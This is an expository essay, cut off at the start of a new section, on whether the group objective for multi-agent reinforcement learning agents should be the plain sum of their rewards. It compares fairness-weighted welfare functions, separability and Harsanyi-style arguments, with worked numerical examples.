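# Should the Training Objective for a Group of AI Agents Be a Sum of Their Rewards?

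## Where rewards are added up, and what separability means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a single number that scores the result. The environment then moves to a new state, and the loop repeats until the run, or episode, ends. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

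The formal model changes little when there are several agents. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, use a foraging game as their running example. Robots move about a grid that holds items. Every robot and item has a level, and a group of robots next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Each robot can move in four directions, try to collect, or do nothing. All of them act at once, the joint action changes the state, and each agent then receives its own observation and reward. Game theorists call this model a stochastic game, and machine learning researchers call it a Markov game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares its definition symbol by symbol with the single-agent definition and finds only two differences. A list of actions replaces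 the single action, and a list of rewards, "one number per head", replaces the single reward.

A group of agents needs a group objective because each agent has its own reward. A single agent's policies can be ranked by their return. With two agents, one joint policy may yield returns of 10 and 0 and another 4 and 4, and "maximize the return" has no meaning until somebody decides how to combine the two numbers. A function that combines them is a group objective, which economists call a social welfare function.

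The problem is hard to see in some games. If all agents always receive the same reward, their returns rise and fall together, and any sensible objective ranks the available policies the same way. In a two-player game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the total is zero whatever the players do. The choice of objective matters in the many games between these extremes, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

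### Training reward, group objective, metric

"Adding up the rewards" can mean three things. A designer can add rewards to create the signal each agent learns from, to define what the group should achieve, or to compute the score reported in a results table. Choosing to add rewards for one of these purposes does not require adding them for the others.

A designer can add up the agents' rewards to form the training reward. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that communicate while they learn to predict their environment, did this in four games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments: Daycare, Cooperative Mining and two versions of Collaborative Cooking. The games give each agent its own reward. The researchers replaced these with a single global reward, their sum, which made each game fully cooperative. Sometimes a designer has to combine the rewards in some way. Under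 central learning, one policy chooses the actions of all the agents, and ordinary single-agent algorithms can learn from only one number at a time, so the designer must turn the list (r₁, …, rₙ) into a single r. Albrecht and colleagues write that it is less clear how to do this outside games with a common reward, but they offer r = r₁ + … + rₙ as an option for a designer who wants high total welfare.

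In their own test, training on the sum of rewards did not change the final policy. Two level-1 robots share an 11-by-11 grid with one level-1 item and one level-2 item. The small item gives a reward of ⅓ to whichever robot takes it. The large item needs both robots and gives ⅓ to each. A central learner trained on r₁ + r₂, while two independent learners each trained on their own reward. Both methods learned the same 13-step joint policy, in which one robot picks up the small item on its way to the large one while the other goes straight to the large item and waits. The independent learners reached this policy sooner because each had only 6 actions to explore in a state where the central learner had 36. Before discounting, one robot ends up with ⅔ and the other with ⅓.

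In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get a reward of 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives an agent a higher reward whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, with a total of 2, although mutual cooperation would have given 6. A situation like this is called a social dilemma. The bad result comes from letting each agent pursue its own reward, not from using the sum as the group objective, since mutual cooperation gives the highest sum.

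The group objective is the quantity the designer wants to maximize, whatever signal the agents learn from. Albrecht and colleagues define the welfare of a joint policy as the sum of the agents' expected returns. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) write in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing this sum has been the traditional goal of cooperation in the field.

The sum as an objective is easily confused with the sum as a training reward because, if all agents use the same discount, adding rewards across agents at each step and then over time gives the same total as adding over time first and then across agents. An agent that trains on the step-by-step total therefore trains on the sum of returns. Other objectives, such as the product of returns, do not split up this way. Suppose agent 1 receives 5 at the first step and 0 at the second, while agent 2 receives 0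 and then 5. Without discounting, the product of their returns is 25, but the product of their rewards is 0 at both steps. A designer who wanted a high product of returns could not get it by using the product of rewards as the training reward at each step.

Rewards are also added up in evaluation metrics. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) put trained agents into games with unfamiliar partners and report the mean return of the trained agents only, which is the sum of those agents' returns divided by their number. They decided against using the total over all players as a general metric because it is always zero in zero-sum games. They also suggest measuring inequality among the other players as a secondary check, which makes sense because two agents have a mean return of 5 whether their returns are (5, 5) or (10, 0).

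Researchers can report several metrics side by side. *FairDICE* (2025) deals with one agent that has several goals, but the arithmetic is the same as for several agents. It optimizes one objective and reports the sum of returns, the sum of their logarithms, and Jain's index, which is (R₁ + … + Rₙ)² divided by n(R₁² + … + Rₙ²). Jain's index equals 1 when all returns are equal and 1/n when one agent has everything. It is 0.5 for (10, 0) but 1 for both (4, 4) and (0.1, 0.1), so it makes a poor objective on its own. Some designers therefore combine such an index with total reward, an approach that *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) distinguishes from building fairness into the group objective.

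Two other sums in the same literature are unrelated to the choice of objective. Albrecht and colleagues describe value decomposition networks, a method for games in which the agents already share one reward. It estimates the value of a joint action as a sum of one term per agent, which helps with credit assignment, or working out whose action caused the reward. They also recommend, as a programming tip, adding the agents' training losses so that one optimizer can update all the networks together. If the networks share no parameters, each agent still learns only from its own reward.

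### Five group objectives

R₁, …, Rₙ are the returns of n agents. If chance affects the returns, it matters whether a formula uses expected or realized returns, unless the formula is a plain sum. The examples below involve no chance.

The plain sum is

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ.

Dividing the sum by the number of agents, n, gives the mean, which ranks options the same way as the sum as long as the group size stays fixed. Putting a fixed weight on each agent's reward gives a weighted sum. Both are additive objectives.

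A sum of concave transforms is

f(R₁) + f(R₂) + … + f(Rₙ),

where f is increasing and concave, meaning that each further unit of return adds less than the unit before. The square root is a simple choice. The most common family is α-fairness, which network engineers use to divide bandwidth among users. It sets f(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α), or f(x) = ln x when α = 1. At α = 0 this is the plain sum. As α grows, low returns dominate, and in the limit only the lowest return counts. Xu and colleagues train agents on this family. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent one, the generalized means, whose exponent p corresponds to 1 − α.

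Nash welfare is the product

R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ,

or its n-th root, the geometric mean, which ranks options the same way. The name refers to John Nash's solution to the problem of two people bargaining. Readers of the textbook should know that Albrecht and colleagues call the product "fairness" and reserve "welfare" for the sum, which is narrower than the usage in economics.

Maximin is

min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ).

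It also goes by the names egalitarian and Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

The generalized Gini objective starts by sorting the returns from lowest to highest, R₍₁₎ ≤ R₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ R₍ₙ₎, and then takes

w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + wₙR₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0.

The weights belong to positions in the ranking, not to particular agents. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to the economist John Weymark's 1981 work on income inequality, and notes that a weight of 1 on the lowest return and 0 on the rest turns it into maximin. Equal weights turn it into the plain sum. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the minimum, the Gini objective and the product to the expected returns of several learning agents.

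### Why (10, 0) against (4, 4) is a complaint against the sum

Fan and colleagues illustrate the basic complaint by noting that an equal-weight sum ranks returns of 10 and 0 above returns of 4 and 4. The table shows how all five objectives rank these two options. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Group objective | Formula for two agents | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
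| Plain sum | R₁ + R₂ | 10 | 8 | (10, 0) |
| Sum of square roots | √R₁ + √R₂ | 3.16 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Nash welfare | R₁ × R₂ | 0 | 16 | (4, 4) |
| Maximin | lower return | 0 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Generalized Gini, weights 2 and 1 | 2 × lower + higher | 10 | 12 | (4, 4) |

Only the plain sum favors the lopsided option, but the results in two of the other rows depend on a parameter. Within the α-fair family, (4, 4) wins only when α exceeds about 0.24 (the square root corresponds to α = 0.5). Under the Gini objective, (4, 4) wins only when the weight on the lower return is more than 1.5 times the weight on the higher one. With weights of 1.2 and 1, the lopsided option would win by 10 to 8.8. A "fair" objective therefore doesn't guarantee an even outcome, because its penalty for unevenness can be too small to change which option wins.

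A designer who keeps the sum and adjusts its weights may only change which agent is neglected. Fan and colleagues describe an invented delivery company whose learning system raises the number of completed deliveries while service to some places gets worse. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those places, service to other places gets worse. A small calculation shows the same pattern. Suppose the available returns for two agents are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the weights a and b are positive. For (4, 4) to have the highest weighted sum, 4a + 4b must be at least 10a and also at least 10b. Adding the two conditions gives 8(a + b) ≥ 10(a + b), which is impossible, so no choice of positive weights selects the even option.

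The sum neither favours nor penalises inequality in itself. Albrecht and colleagues compare returns of (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3), for which the sum is always 6 while the product rises from 5 to 8 to 9. In the terms of *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the plain sum satisfies efficiency, because it rises when one agent gets more and no agent gets less, and impartiality, because swapping the agents' names does not change it. It generally fails equity, because moving reward from a well-off agent to a badly-off one does not raise it.

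The strength of the complaint depends on what the returns represent. In the delivery example, they measure how well the company serves different customers, so a customer with a return of 0 has a grievance. If the returns belong to two warehouse robots and the owner cares only about the number of parcels, a return of 0 for one robot harms no one.

### Separability

The five objectives also differ, less obviously, in whether a decision can depend on the return of an agent it doesn't affect. Suppose a decision affects two agents in a group of three, and the third gets the same return either way. Should the third agent's return influence the decision?

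An objective is separable if, for every way of splitting the group into two parts, its ranking of one part's possible returns stays the same whatever fixed returns the other part has. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) give this definition in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*. They call the property "elimination of (the influence of) indifferent individuals", where an indifferent individual is someone who does equally well under both options being compared.

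The generalized Gini objective fails this test. For example, the weights could be 3, 2 and 1, from the lowest return to the highest. Agents 1 and 2 can have returns of (8, 8) or (4, 15), and the choice does not affect agent 3's return.

If agent 3 has 0, the first option, sorted, is 0, 8, 8 and scores 3×0 + 2×8 + 1×8 = 24. The second is 0, 4, 15 and scores 3×0 + 2×4 + 1×15 = 23, so (8, 8) ranks higher.

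Now suppose agent 3 has 20. The first option is 8, 8, 20 and scores 24 + 16 + 20 = 60. The second is 4, 15, 20 and scores 12 + 30 + 20 = 62, so (4, 15) ranks higher.

The ranking flipped even though nothing changed for agents 1 and 2. For three agents with these weights, the Gini score can be rewritten as twice the total return minus the gap between the highest and lowest returns. Going from (8, 8) to (4, 15) raises the total by 3, which adds 6 points to the score. When agent 3's return is 0, the move also widens the gap from 8 to 15, which subtracts 7 points. When agent 3's return is 20, the gap only widens from 12 to 16, which subtracts 4. The ranking flips when agent 3's return passes 13.

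Here are all five objectives on the same choice.

| Group objective | (8, 8), third at 0 | (4, 15), third at 0 | (8, 8), third at 20 | (4, 15), third at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 16 | 19 | 36 | 39 |
| Sum of square roots | 5.66 | 5.87 | 10.13 | 10.35 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 0 | 1,280 | 1,200 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 3, 2, 1 | 24 | 23 | 60 | 62 |

In both cases, (4, 15) is ahead by 3 under the plain sum and by 0.22 under the sum of square roots. The margin must stay the same under any sum in which each agent's term depends only on that agent, because agent 3 adds the same amount to both options and that amount cancels in the comparison.

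Maximin fails the test. If agent 3's return is 0, the lowest return is 0 under either option, so maximin ranks them equally. If agent 3's return is 20, maximin ranks (8, 8) first. An agent whose return is the same under both options can therefore determine whether the other two agents' returns affect the ranking. A common refinement, leximin, fixes this by comparing the second-lowest returns when the lowest ones tie, then the third-lowest, and so on. Leximin is separable, and it ranks (8, 8) first whatever agent 3's return is.

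A controller with a separable objective can decide a tradeoff between robots 1 and 2 without looking up robot 3's return, while a controller with a Gini objective needs every robot's return. Whether this dependence is a defect is debatable. Someone who thinks the gaps within a group matter will expect the third robot's return to count, since it affects the size of those gaps.

### Objectives that are separable without being plain sums

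An objective can be separable without being a plain sum. For example, the sum of the square roots of the rewards passes the separability test, but it ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0), while the plain sum ranks them the other way. So a designer who rejects the plain sum because it does not respond to how reward is spread does not yet have a reason to reject separability.

Blackorby and colleagues set out how far separability takes one towards a sum. If a group objective is continuous, rises with every individual's utility and is separable, then it ranks options by

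φ₁(u₁) + φ₂(u₂) + … + φₙ(uₙ)

for some increasing functions φ₁, …, φₙ of the individual utilities, which here play the part of returns. If the objective also treats individuals symmetrically, all of these functions are the same. The theorem does not say that φ(u) = u. It leaves room for a square root, a logarithm or any other increasing curve, and the three economists complain of a great deal of confusion in the literature on this point. Theorems that single out the plain sum need further assumptions. Leximin falls outside the result because it is not continuous: a tiny change in the lowest return outweighs any change elsewhere.

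The theorem needs at least three agents. With two, any objective that rises with each agent's return passes the test automatically, because when a choice affects only one agent, the objective always ranks the options by that agent's return.

Nash welfare looks like a counterexample, being a product, but for positive returns it is separable. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

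ln(R₁ × R₂ × R₃) = ln R₁ + ln R₂ + ln R₃.

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the product of returns and the sum of their logs rank any two options the same way. In the example, (8, 8) gives a product of 64 and (4, 15) gives 60. Multiplying both by agent 3's return does not change which is larger, as long as that return is positive. Nash welfare is therefore the α = 1 member of the α-fair family.

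The α-fair and Gini families both range from the plain sum to maximin, but the objectives in between differ in separability. For positive returns, every α-fair objective with a finite α is separable. With three or more agents, a Gini objective is separable only if all its weights are equal, in which case it is a plain sum.

The condition that returns be positive matters. If one agent's return is zero, the product is zero whatever the others get, which is why the table shows a tie when agent 3 has 0. Returns of (0, 100, 100) then score no better than (0, 1, 1). This violates separability, because an agent whom the choice does not affect has removed the difference between the options. If two agents are at zero, raising one of them still leaves the product at zero. Negative returns are a worse problem. Albrecht and colleagues point out in a footnote that (−0.1, 1, 1) would count as less fair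 than (−0.1, −100, 100), because the first product is −0.1 and the second, which has two negative factors, is +1,000. The plain sum, maximin and the Gini objective do not have these problems.

The usual fix is to add a positive constant ν to each return before applying the transform, as Xu and colleagues do. The result is still separable, because ln(R + ν) depends on only one agent's return. But the size of ν affects the ranking. With ν = 1, the options (10, 0) and (4, 4) become (11, 1) and (5, 5), whose products are 11 and 25, so the even option ranks higher. With ν = 10, they become (20, 10) and (14, 14), whose products are 200 and 196, so the uneven option ranks higher. The two options tie at ν = 8. When ν is much larger than the returns, the logarithm is almost a straight line over their range, and the objective ranks options much as the plain sum would.

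## The case for the plain sum

Under separability, a designer can still add up square roots or logarithms of the returns instead of the returns themselves. In the best-known argument for leaving the returns untransformed, the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum in 1955 from assumptions about choice under risk. Other writers start from separability and look for a reason to drop the transform.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

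The individuals in Harsanyi's theorem choose between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a joint policy produces one whenever chance plays a part in the environment. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet certain axioms, there is a utility function U such that the person prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when the expected value of U is higher under p. The axioms require the person to rank all lotteries consistently, and the ranking must not jump when probabilities change slightly. They also require independence. For example, someone who prefers x to y must prefer a 30% chance of x to a 30% chance of y when the other 70% leads to the same z in both cases.

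Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three assumptions:

1. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. So do the preferences of a "social observer", who ranks the lotteries on the group's behalf.
3. The observer respects the Pareto principle. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one individual prefers p and nobody prefers q, the observer prefers p.

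Take any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ for the individuals and W for the observer. Then there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

If the returns are the agents' utilities, these assumptions require an observer who treats the agents alike to prefer (10, 0) to (4, 4). Such an observer is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so by independence a coin flip between them is as good as either. Each agent expects 5 from the flip and is therefore indifferent between it and a certain (5, 5), so by the Pareto principle the observer must be too. That makes (10, 0) as good as (5, 5), which both agents prefer to (4, 4). An observer who wants to rank (4, 4) above (10, 0) has to reject one of these steps. The economist Peter Diamond rejected independence because he thought the flip fairer than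 giving everything to agent 1.

The general proof uses the same argument. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, uses mixture-preserving utility functions, meaning that the utility of a 30–70 mixture of p and q is 0.3U(p) + 0.7U(q). By Pareto indifference, two lotteries that give every individual the same utility get the same W, so W depends only on the list (U₁, …, Uₙ). Mixing two lotteries mixes every entry in the list in the same proportions, and W too. The rule that turns lists into scores must therefore give the average of two lists the average of their scores. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does that. A concave transform fails because it scores the average of two lists higher than the average of their scores. The strict half of the Pareto principle lets one choose positive weights.

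The weights need not be equal, and Amartya Sen objected that they depend on which utility functions are chosen to represent the agents' preferences. If U₁ represents agent 1's preferences, so does 10U₁, and dividing the weight a₁ by 10 restores the old ranking. Sen wanted weights that stay the same for all utility functions, and in particular weights of 1. Mongin's version of the theorem meets part of this demand. It assumes that the observer has a rule for ranking options under every possible set of utility functions, and that the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities those two options yield. If the set of lotteries is at least two-dimensional, the same weights then apply to all utility functions. Equal weights require the further assumption that individuals are treated symmetrically. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, adds this as an axiom of anonymity, provided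 that everyone's utility is already measured in a common unit.

Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem is a separate argument that gives equal weights directly. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being each of the n individuals, with that individual's preferences and circumstances. If the observer satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and accepts each individual's own ranking when imagining being that individual, the observer ranks lotteries by the average of the n utilities. For a fixed group, this gives the same ranking as the plain sum. Critics have disputed most parts of this argument. John Rawls denied that ignorance of one's identity justifies equal probabilities, or any probabilities. Others doubt that an observer who has set aside all personal preferences is still anybody in particular. Mongin and Pivato also report a variant by Simon Grant and colleagues, in which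 the observer may treat a lottery over identities differently from a lottery over outcomes. This variant yields a sum of transformed utilities instead of the plain sum.

### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Sen's best-known objection concerns the numbers in the sum. Suppose someone prefers a fair coin flip for $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. In von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities,

U(1000) − U(500) > U(500) − U(0).

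The inequality reflects this person's attitude to risk and doesn't show that the second $500 would do them more good than the first. The cube of a positive U orders all lotteries exactly as U does, but cubing can change which of two differences in utility is larger. U and its rescalings aU + b differ from the other functions that represent the preferences only in that they make a lottery's utility equal the expected utility of its outcomes. A utilitarian who adds up utilities wants to add up amounts of welfare, and nothing in the axioms makes U or its rescalings the measure of welfare.

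Suppose two people have welfare levels w₁ and w₂ and are cautious about their own welfare, so that their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are √w₁ and √w₂. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is √w₁ + √w₂, which ranks welfare levels of (4, 4) above (10, 0). The theorem holds, but the result is a sum of concave transforms of welfare, which the theorem's user hoped to exclude.

Mongin and Pivato think that Sen's followers often overreach. These utilities might not measure welfare, but showing that they do not would take a separate argument. Several systems of extra axioms now rule out the cubes and other non-linear transforms, and each should be judged on its merits. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) go further and argue that Harsanyi was right to draw a utilitarian conclusion from the theory. Both sides can accept the additively separable form. Even if the measurement question stays open, the observer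 still ranks lotteries by adding one term per individual, with an unknown increasing transform inside each term. This is a substantial result about group objectives, but it is not an argument for the plain sum.

### Agents with different beliefs

Harsanyi assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to a lottery's outcomes. Leonard Savage's theory of choice drops this assumption and derives each person's probabilities from that person's preferences, so two people can assign different probabilities to the same event. Mongin proved in 1995 that the aggregation theorem then no longer holds. His result applies when two individuals and the observer all satisfy Savage's axioms, the observer respects the Pareto principle, and the two individuals rank at least one pair of options the same way. Under these conditions, individuals with different utility functions must assign the same probability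 to every event.

Mongin and Pivato attribute the problem to what they call spurious unanimity. Individuals A and B consider a gamble whose result depends on which of two states is true.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A's utility from the gamble | 20 | −10 |
| B's utility from the gamble | −10 | 20 |

Doing nothing gives each of them 0. A's expected utility from the gamble is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, and B's is also 8, so both want it, and under the Pareto principle the observer should approve it. But A wants it because A thinks state 1 is more likely, and B wants it because B thinks state 2 is. They disagree about the facts and about which result is good, and together these disagreements lead them to the same choice.

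In this example the gamble raises the total by 10 in either state. If each −10 were −25 instead, the total would be −5 in either state, but both individuals would still want the gamble because each would expect 12 − 10 = 2. An observer who adds up realized utilities would therefore have to reject an option that everyone prefers.

The obvious repairs have drawbacks. Weakening Savage's axioms helps little, because the conflict remains as long as the observer and the individuals prefer an option that is better in every state. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only where the individuals agree on the relevant probabilities. They recover a weighted sum of utilities over final outcomes, with an average of the individuals' probabilities. But averaging can discard information. Suppose A and B both give states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.49, 0.02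 and 0.49. A then learns that state 3 is false, and B learns that state 1 is false. A now gives state 1 a probability of 0.96, B gives state 3 the same, and the average gives state 2 only 0.04, even though their combined information shows that state 2 is the true one.

Robots with different sensors are often in A's and B's position. Whether this matters depends on who computes the expected returns. A designer who trains agents in a simulator estimates all their returns from the same simulated episodes, so one set of probabilities applies to everyone, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. The problem arises again if the group's decision relies on each agent's own forecast of its return, for example when separately trained agents vote on a plan. Different discount rates can produce the same kind of impossibility as different probabilities, according to a result by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv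 that Mongin and Pivato mention.

### Ignoring the unaffected

An argument from separability, which does not involve lotteries, rests on a theorem about rankings for three or more individuals. If such a ranking is continuous, symmetric and separable, and rises with each individual's utility, it must order outcomes by a sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ). *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) derives the theorem from results by the economists Gérard Debreu and William Gorman.

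An example shows why the third individual matters. Suppose that raising agent 1 from 1 to 4 exactly makes up for agent 2 falling from 1 to 0, and so does raising agent 1 from 4 to 9. Measured against agent 2, the two steps are equally valuable. Suppose also that the step from 1 to 4 makes up for agent 3 falling from 9 to 4. Because each trade must hold whatever the remaining agent has, the following four lists of returns are all equally good:

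(9, 0, 4), (4, 1, 4), (1, 1, 9), (4, 0, 9).

The first and last lists in the chain show that agent 1's step from 4 to 9 also makes up for agent 3's fall from 9 to 4. Steps that are equal when measured against agent 2 are therefore also equal when measured against agent 3. Counting these steps gives each agent a scale of value, and the group's score is the total number of steps across all agents. Here the scale is the square root of the reward, since the square roots in each list add up to 5. With only two agents, there is no third agent to check the scale against.

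The argument now depends entirely on the requirement that the ranking ignore unaffected people. Blackorby and colleagues defend it with a much weaker requirement about the dead. When people choose today, the ranking should not depend on the lifetime utilities of people whose lives are already over and who had the same birth dates, lengths of life and utilities under both options. Few people, for example, would consider the welfare of the ancient Egyptians when choosing a pension policy.

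This modest demand implies full separability. Suppose a choice leaves some living people exactly as well off either way. By Pareto indifference, two histories in which everyone has the same lifetime utility are equally good, even if the dates differ. We can therefore move the unaffected people's lives into the distant past, with their utilities unchanged, without changing the ranking of the options. Those people are now dead, so their utilities don't affect the ranking. Since the ranking is the same as before the move, their utilities didn't affect it when they were alive either.

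The weak point in the argument is the move into the past, which assumes that nothing relevant is lost when people stop being contemporaries. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) favour separability for strangers, but in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* they explain why someone might reject it for people who deal with each other. An egalitarian might care only about inequality between people who trade or belong to the same political community. That view violates separability without making the Egyptians relevant to decisions today. Agents that train together compete for the same items and depend on each other's actions, so the intuition about the dead supports separability less strongly for them than for robots in unconnected warehouses.

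Another argument for separability uses lotteries but not the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber assume that the group prefers an option that is better in every state, and that two options are equally good if each individual faces the same chances under both. The generalized Gini objective with weights 3, 2 and 1 violates one of these assumptions when a designer applies it to realized returns. It ranks (8, 8, 0) above (4, 15, 0), but (4, 15, 20) above (8, 8, 20). Suppose one option gives (8, 8, 0) if a fair coin lands heads and (4, 15, 20) if it lands tails, while another gives (4, 15, 0) on heads and (8, 8, 20) on tails. Each agent faces the same chances under both options, yet the objective ranks the first higher however the coin lands.

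| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (4, 15, 0) | (8, 8, 20) | 41.5 |
| h | (8, 8, 0) | (4, 15, 20) | 43 |

Under both options, agent 1 has an even chance of 4 or 8, agent 2 of 15 or 8, and agent 3 of 0 or 20. No agent has a reason to care which option the designer picks, yet the objective prefers h. The same contradiction arises whenever an objective's ranking of two sure outcomes can be reversed by changing the reward of an agent who gets the same in both. With continuity and one technical assumption, Gustafsson and colleagues derive an expected sum of transformed utilities. Their argument compares only each individual's chances of reaching at least a given level, so it doesn't have to assume that the numbers measure welfare. But it implies that it doesn't matter whether good and bad luck strike the agents together or separately, which many egalitarians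 reject.

### From a transformed sum to the plain sum

A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to gains to the worse off, can accept the whole argument from separability. A sum of square roots, for example, is a prioritarian objective. A further argument is therefore needed to show that g must be a straight line.

In *From Separability to Unweighted Sum*, Ng (1995) considers two existing arguments for utilitarianism only partial because they establish separability but not the unweighted sum. He completes them by adding an "individualism-type axiom", which yields the unweighted sum when combined with separability. Any such axiom has to settle how much a gain to one individual adds to the group's welfare. Blackorby and colleagues offer an explicit one, incremental equity, under which a given change in one person's utility is equally good or bad whoever that person is. Combined with a weak Pareto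 principle, it singles out the plain sum without assuming separability.

A prioritarian rejects incremental equity, which implies that raising one agent's utility from 0 to 1 benefits the group as much as raising another's from 9 to 10. The prioritarian agrees that the two agents gain equally but denies that the two gains must be equally good for the group. Under the sum of square roots, for example, the first adds 1 to the group's score and the second adds about 0.16. Since incremental equity amounts to indifference about moving utility from one agent to another, a prioritarian is likely to see it as a restatement of the conclusion.

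A less direct argument assumes that levels and differences of utility are comparable across people, but that the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility should then not change any ranking. A sum of square roots or logarithms ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0), but adding 10 to every return reverses that order. Blackorby and colleagues report a theorem by Eric Maskin that, with at least three individuals, the plain sum is the only ranking that is continuous, symmetric, strictly Paretian and separable, and that never depends on the common zero or unit. Each condition excludes a rival. For example, the generalized Gini objective does not depend on the zero or the unit but is not separable, while leximin meets both of those conditions but is not continuous.

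Ng himself has little faith in arguments that rule out the plain sum's rivals for lack of information. He compares them to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, in which only dictatorship satisfies a few plausible conditions. Nobody takes that as a recommendation of dictatorship. The information may also be available. If a return of 0 means that no parcels arrived, the zero is not arbitrary, and a designer can reasonably use a square root.

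Ng prefers his own 1975 argument. It assumes that people cannot perceive very small differences in utility, so the smallest perceptible difference can serve as a common unit. His main axiom is that society prefers x to y if nobody prefers y and at least half the individuals prefer x. He derives the unweighted sum from this. The argument is hard to apply to programs, because nothing in an ordinary reward function corresponds to a smallest perceptible difference.

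### Large groups

Someone who rejects separability in principle may still have to follow an additive objective in practice. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study choices that affect some individuals while a large "background population" stays the same either way. They prove that many non-additive objectives come to agree with additive ones as the background grows. If the additive objective ranks one option above another, the non-additive one does too once the background is large enough.

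| Objective | What it approaches | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | The total, minus a fixed charge for each individual | Background average stays fixed |
| Total welfare minus a penalty for inequality | A sum of transformed welfare levels | Background distribution stays fixed and the penalty varies smoothly |
| Rank weights that level off above zero | The plain sum | Nobody affected is worse off than the worst-off in the background |
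| Rank weights that shrink towards zero by a constant factor | A form of leximin, not an additive objective | Background levels lie above, below and between those of the affected individuals |

If rank weights level off, the objective treats almost everyone a choice affects nearly equally in a huge population, because almost all of them have so many people below them in the ranking that their weights are close to the common floor. If the weights instead shrink by a constant factor, such as half at each rank, the worse off of two affected people may have a million fewer people below them, and the ratio between their weights grows without limit as that gap widens. Tarsney and Thomas find the results bizarre. Adding one excellent life can make things worse if enough slightly better lives already exist, and no number of even better lives can make up for it.

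These limits do not all support the plain sum. Most inequality penalties lead to a sum of concave transforms, and the shape of the transform depends on the background. One objective in the paper is total welfare minus α × (mean gap between two agents) × (number of agents), where the mean is over all ordered pairs, including each agent paired with itself. With three agents and α = 3/8, it ranks options in the same order as the Gini weights 3, 2 and 1. As the background grows, each affected agent's term becomes its own return minus 2α times its average distance from the background, plus a constant. In the earlier choice between (8, 8) and (4, 15), with α = 0.25 and a large background, this objective ranks (8, 8) higher if every background agent has a return of 10, and (4, 15) higher if every background agent has a return of 20.

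The number of background agents that counts as "large enough" also varies. With α = 0.25 and a return of 10 for each background agent, the objective ranks (4, 15) above (8, 8) when there are no background agents, ranks them equally when there is one, and ranks (8, 8) higher when there are two or more. With α = 0.22, (8, 8) ranks higher only when there are at least 15. Tarsney and Thomas's definition lets the required number depend on the options being compared, so it sets no single threshold for a large group.

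The result gives little support for a plain sum in a training run with only a handful of agents. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in the working paper of the same title, define the background as the individuals at each welfare level who will exist whatever the agent chooses. Learning compares whole joint policies, and in a social dilemma a change of policy usually alters everybody's return, so there may be no background at all. In a team of fixed size, the result for averages adds nothing, because the mean and the sum already rank all options the same way. A fleet of thousands of robots fits the result better if a dispatcher's decision affects only two of them and leaves the other returns unchanged. Even then, the other robots count as background only if the designer chose to include their returns in the group objective. Tarsney and Thomas, by contrast, can count past people and wild animals as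 background because they ask what makes a whole world better.

### Is a programmed reward a utility?

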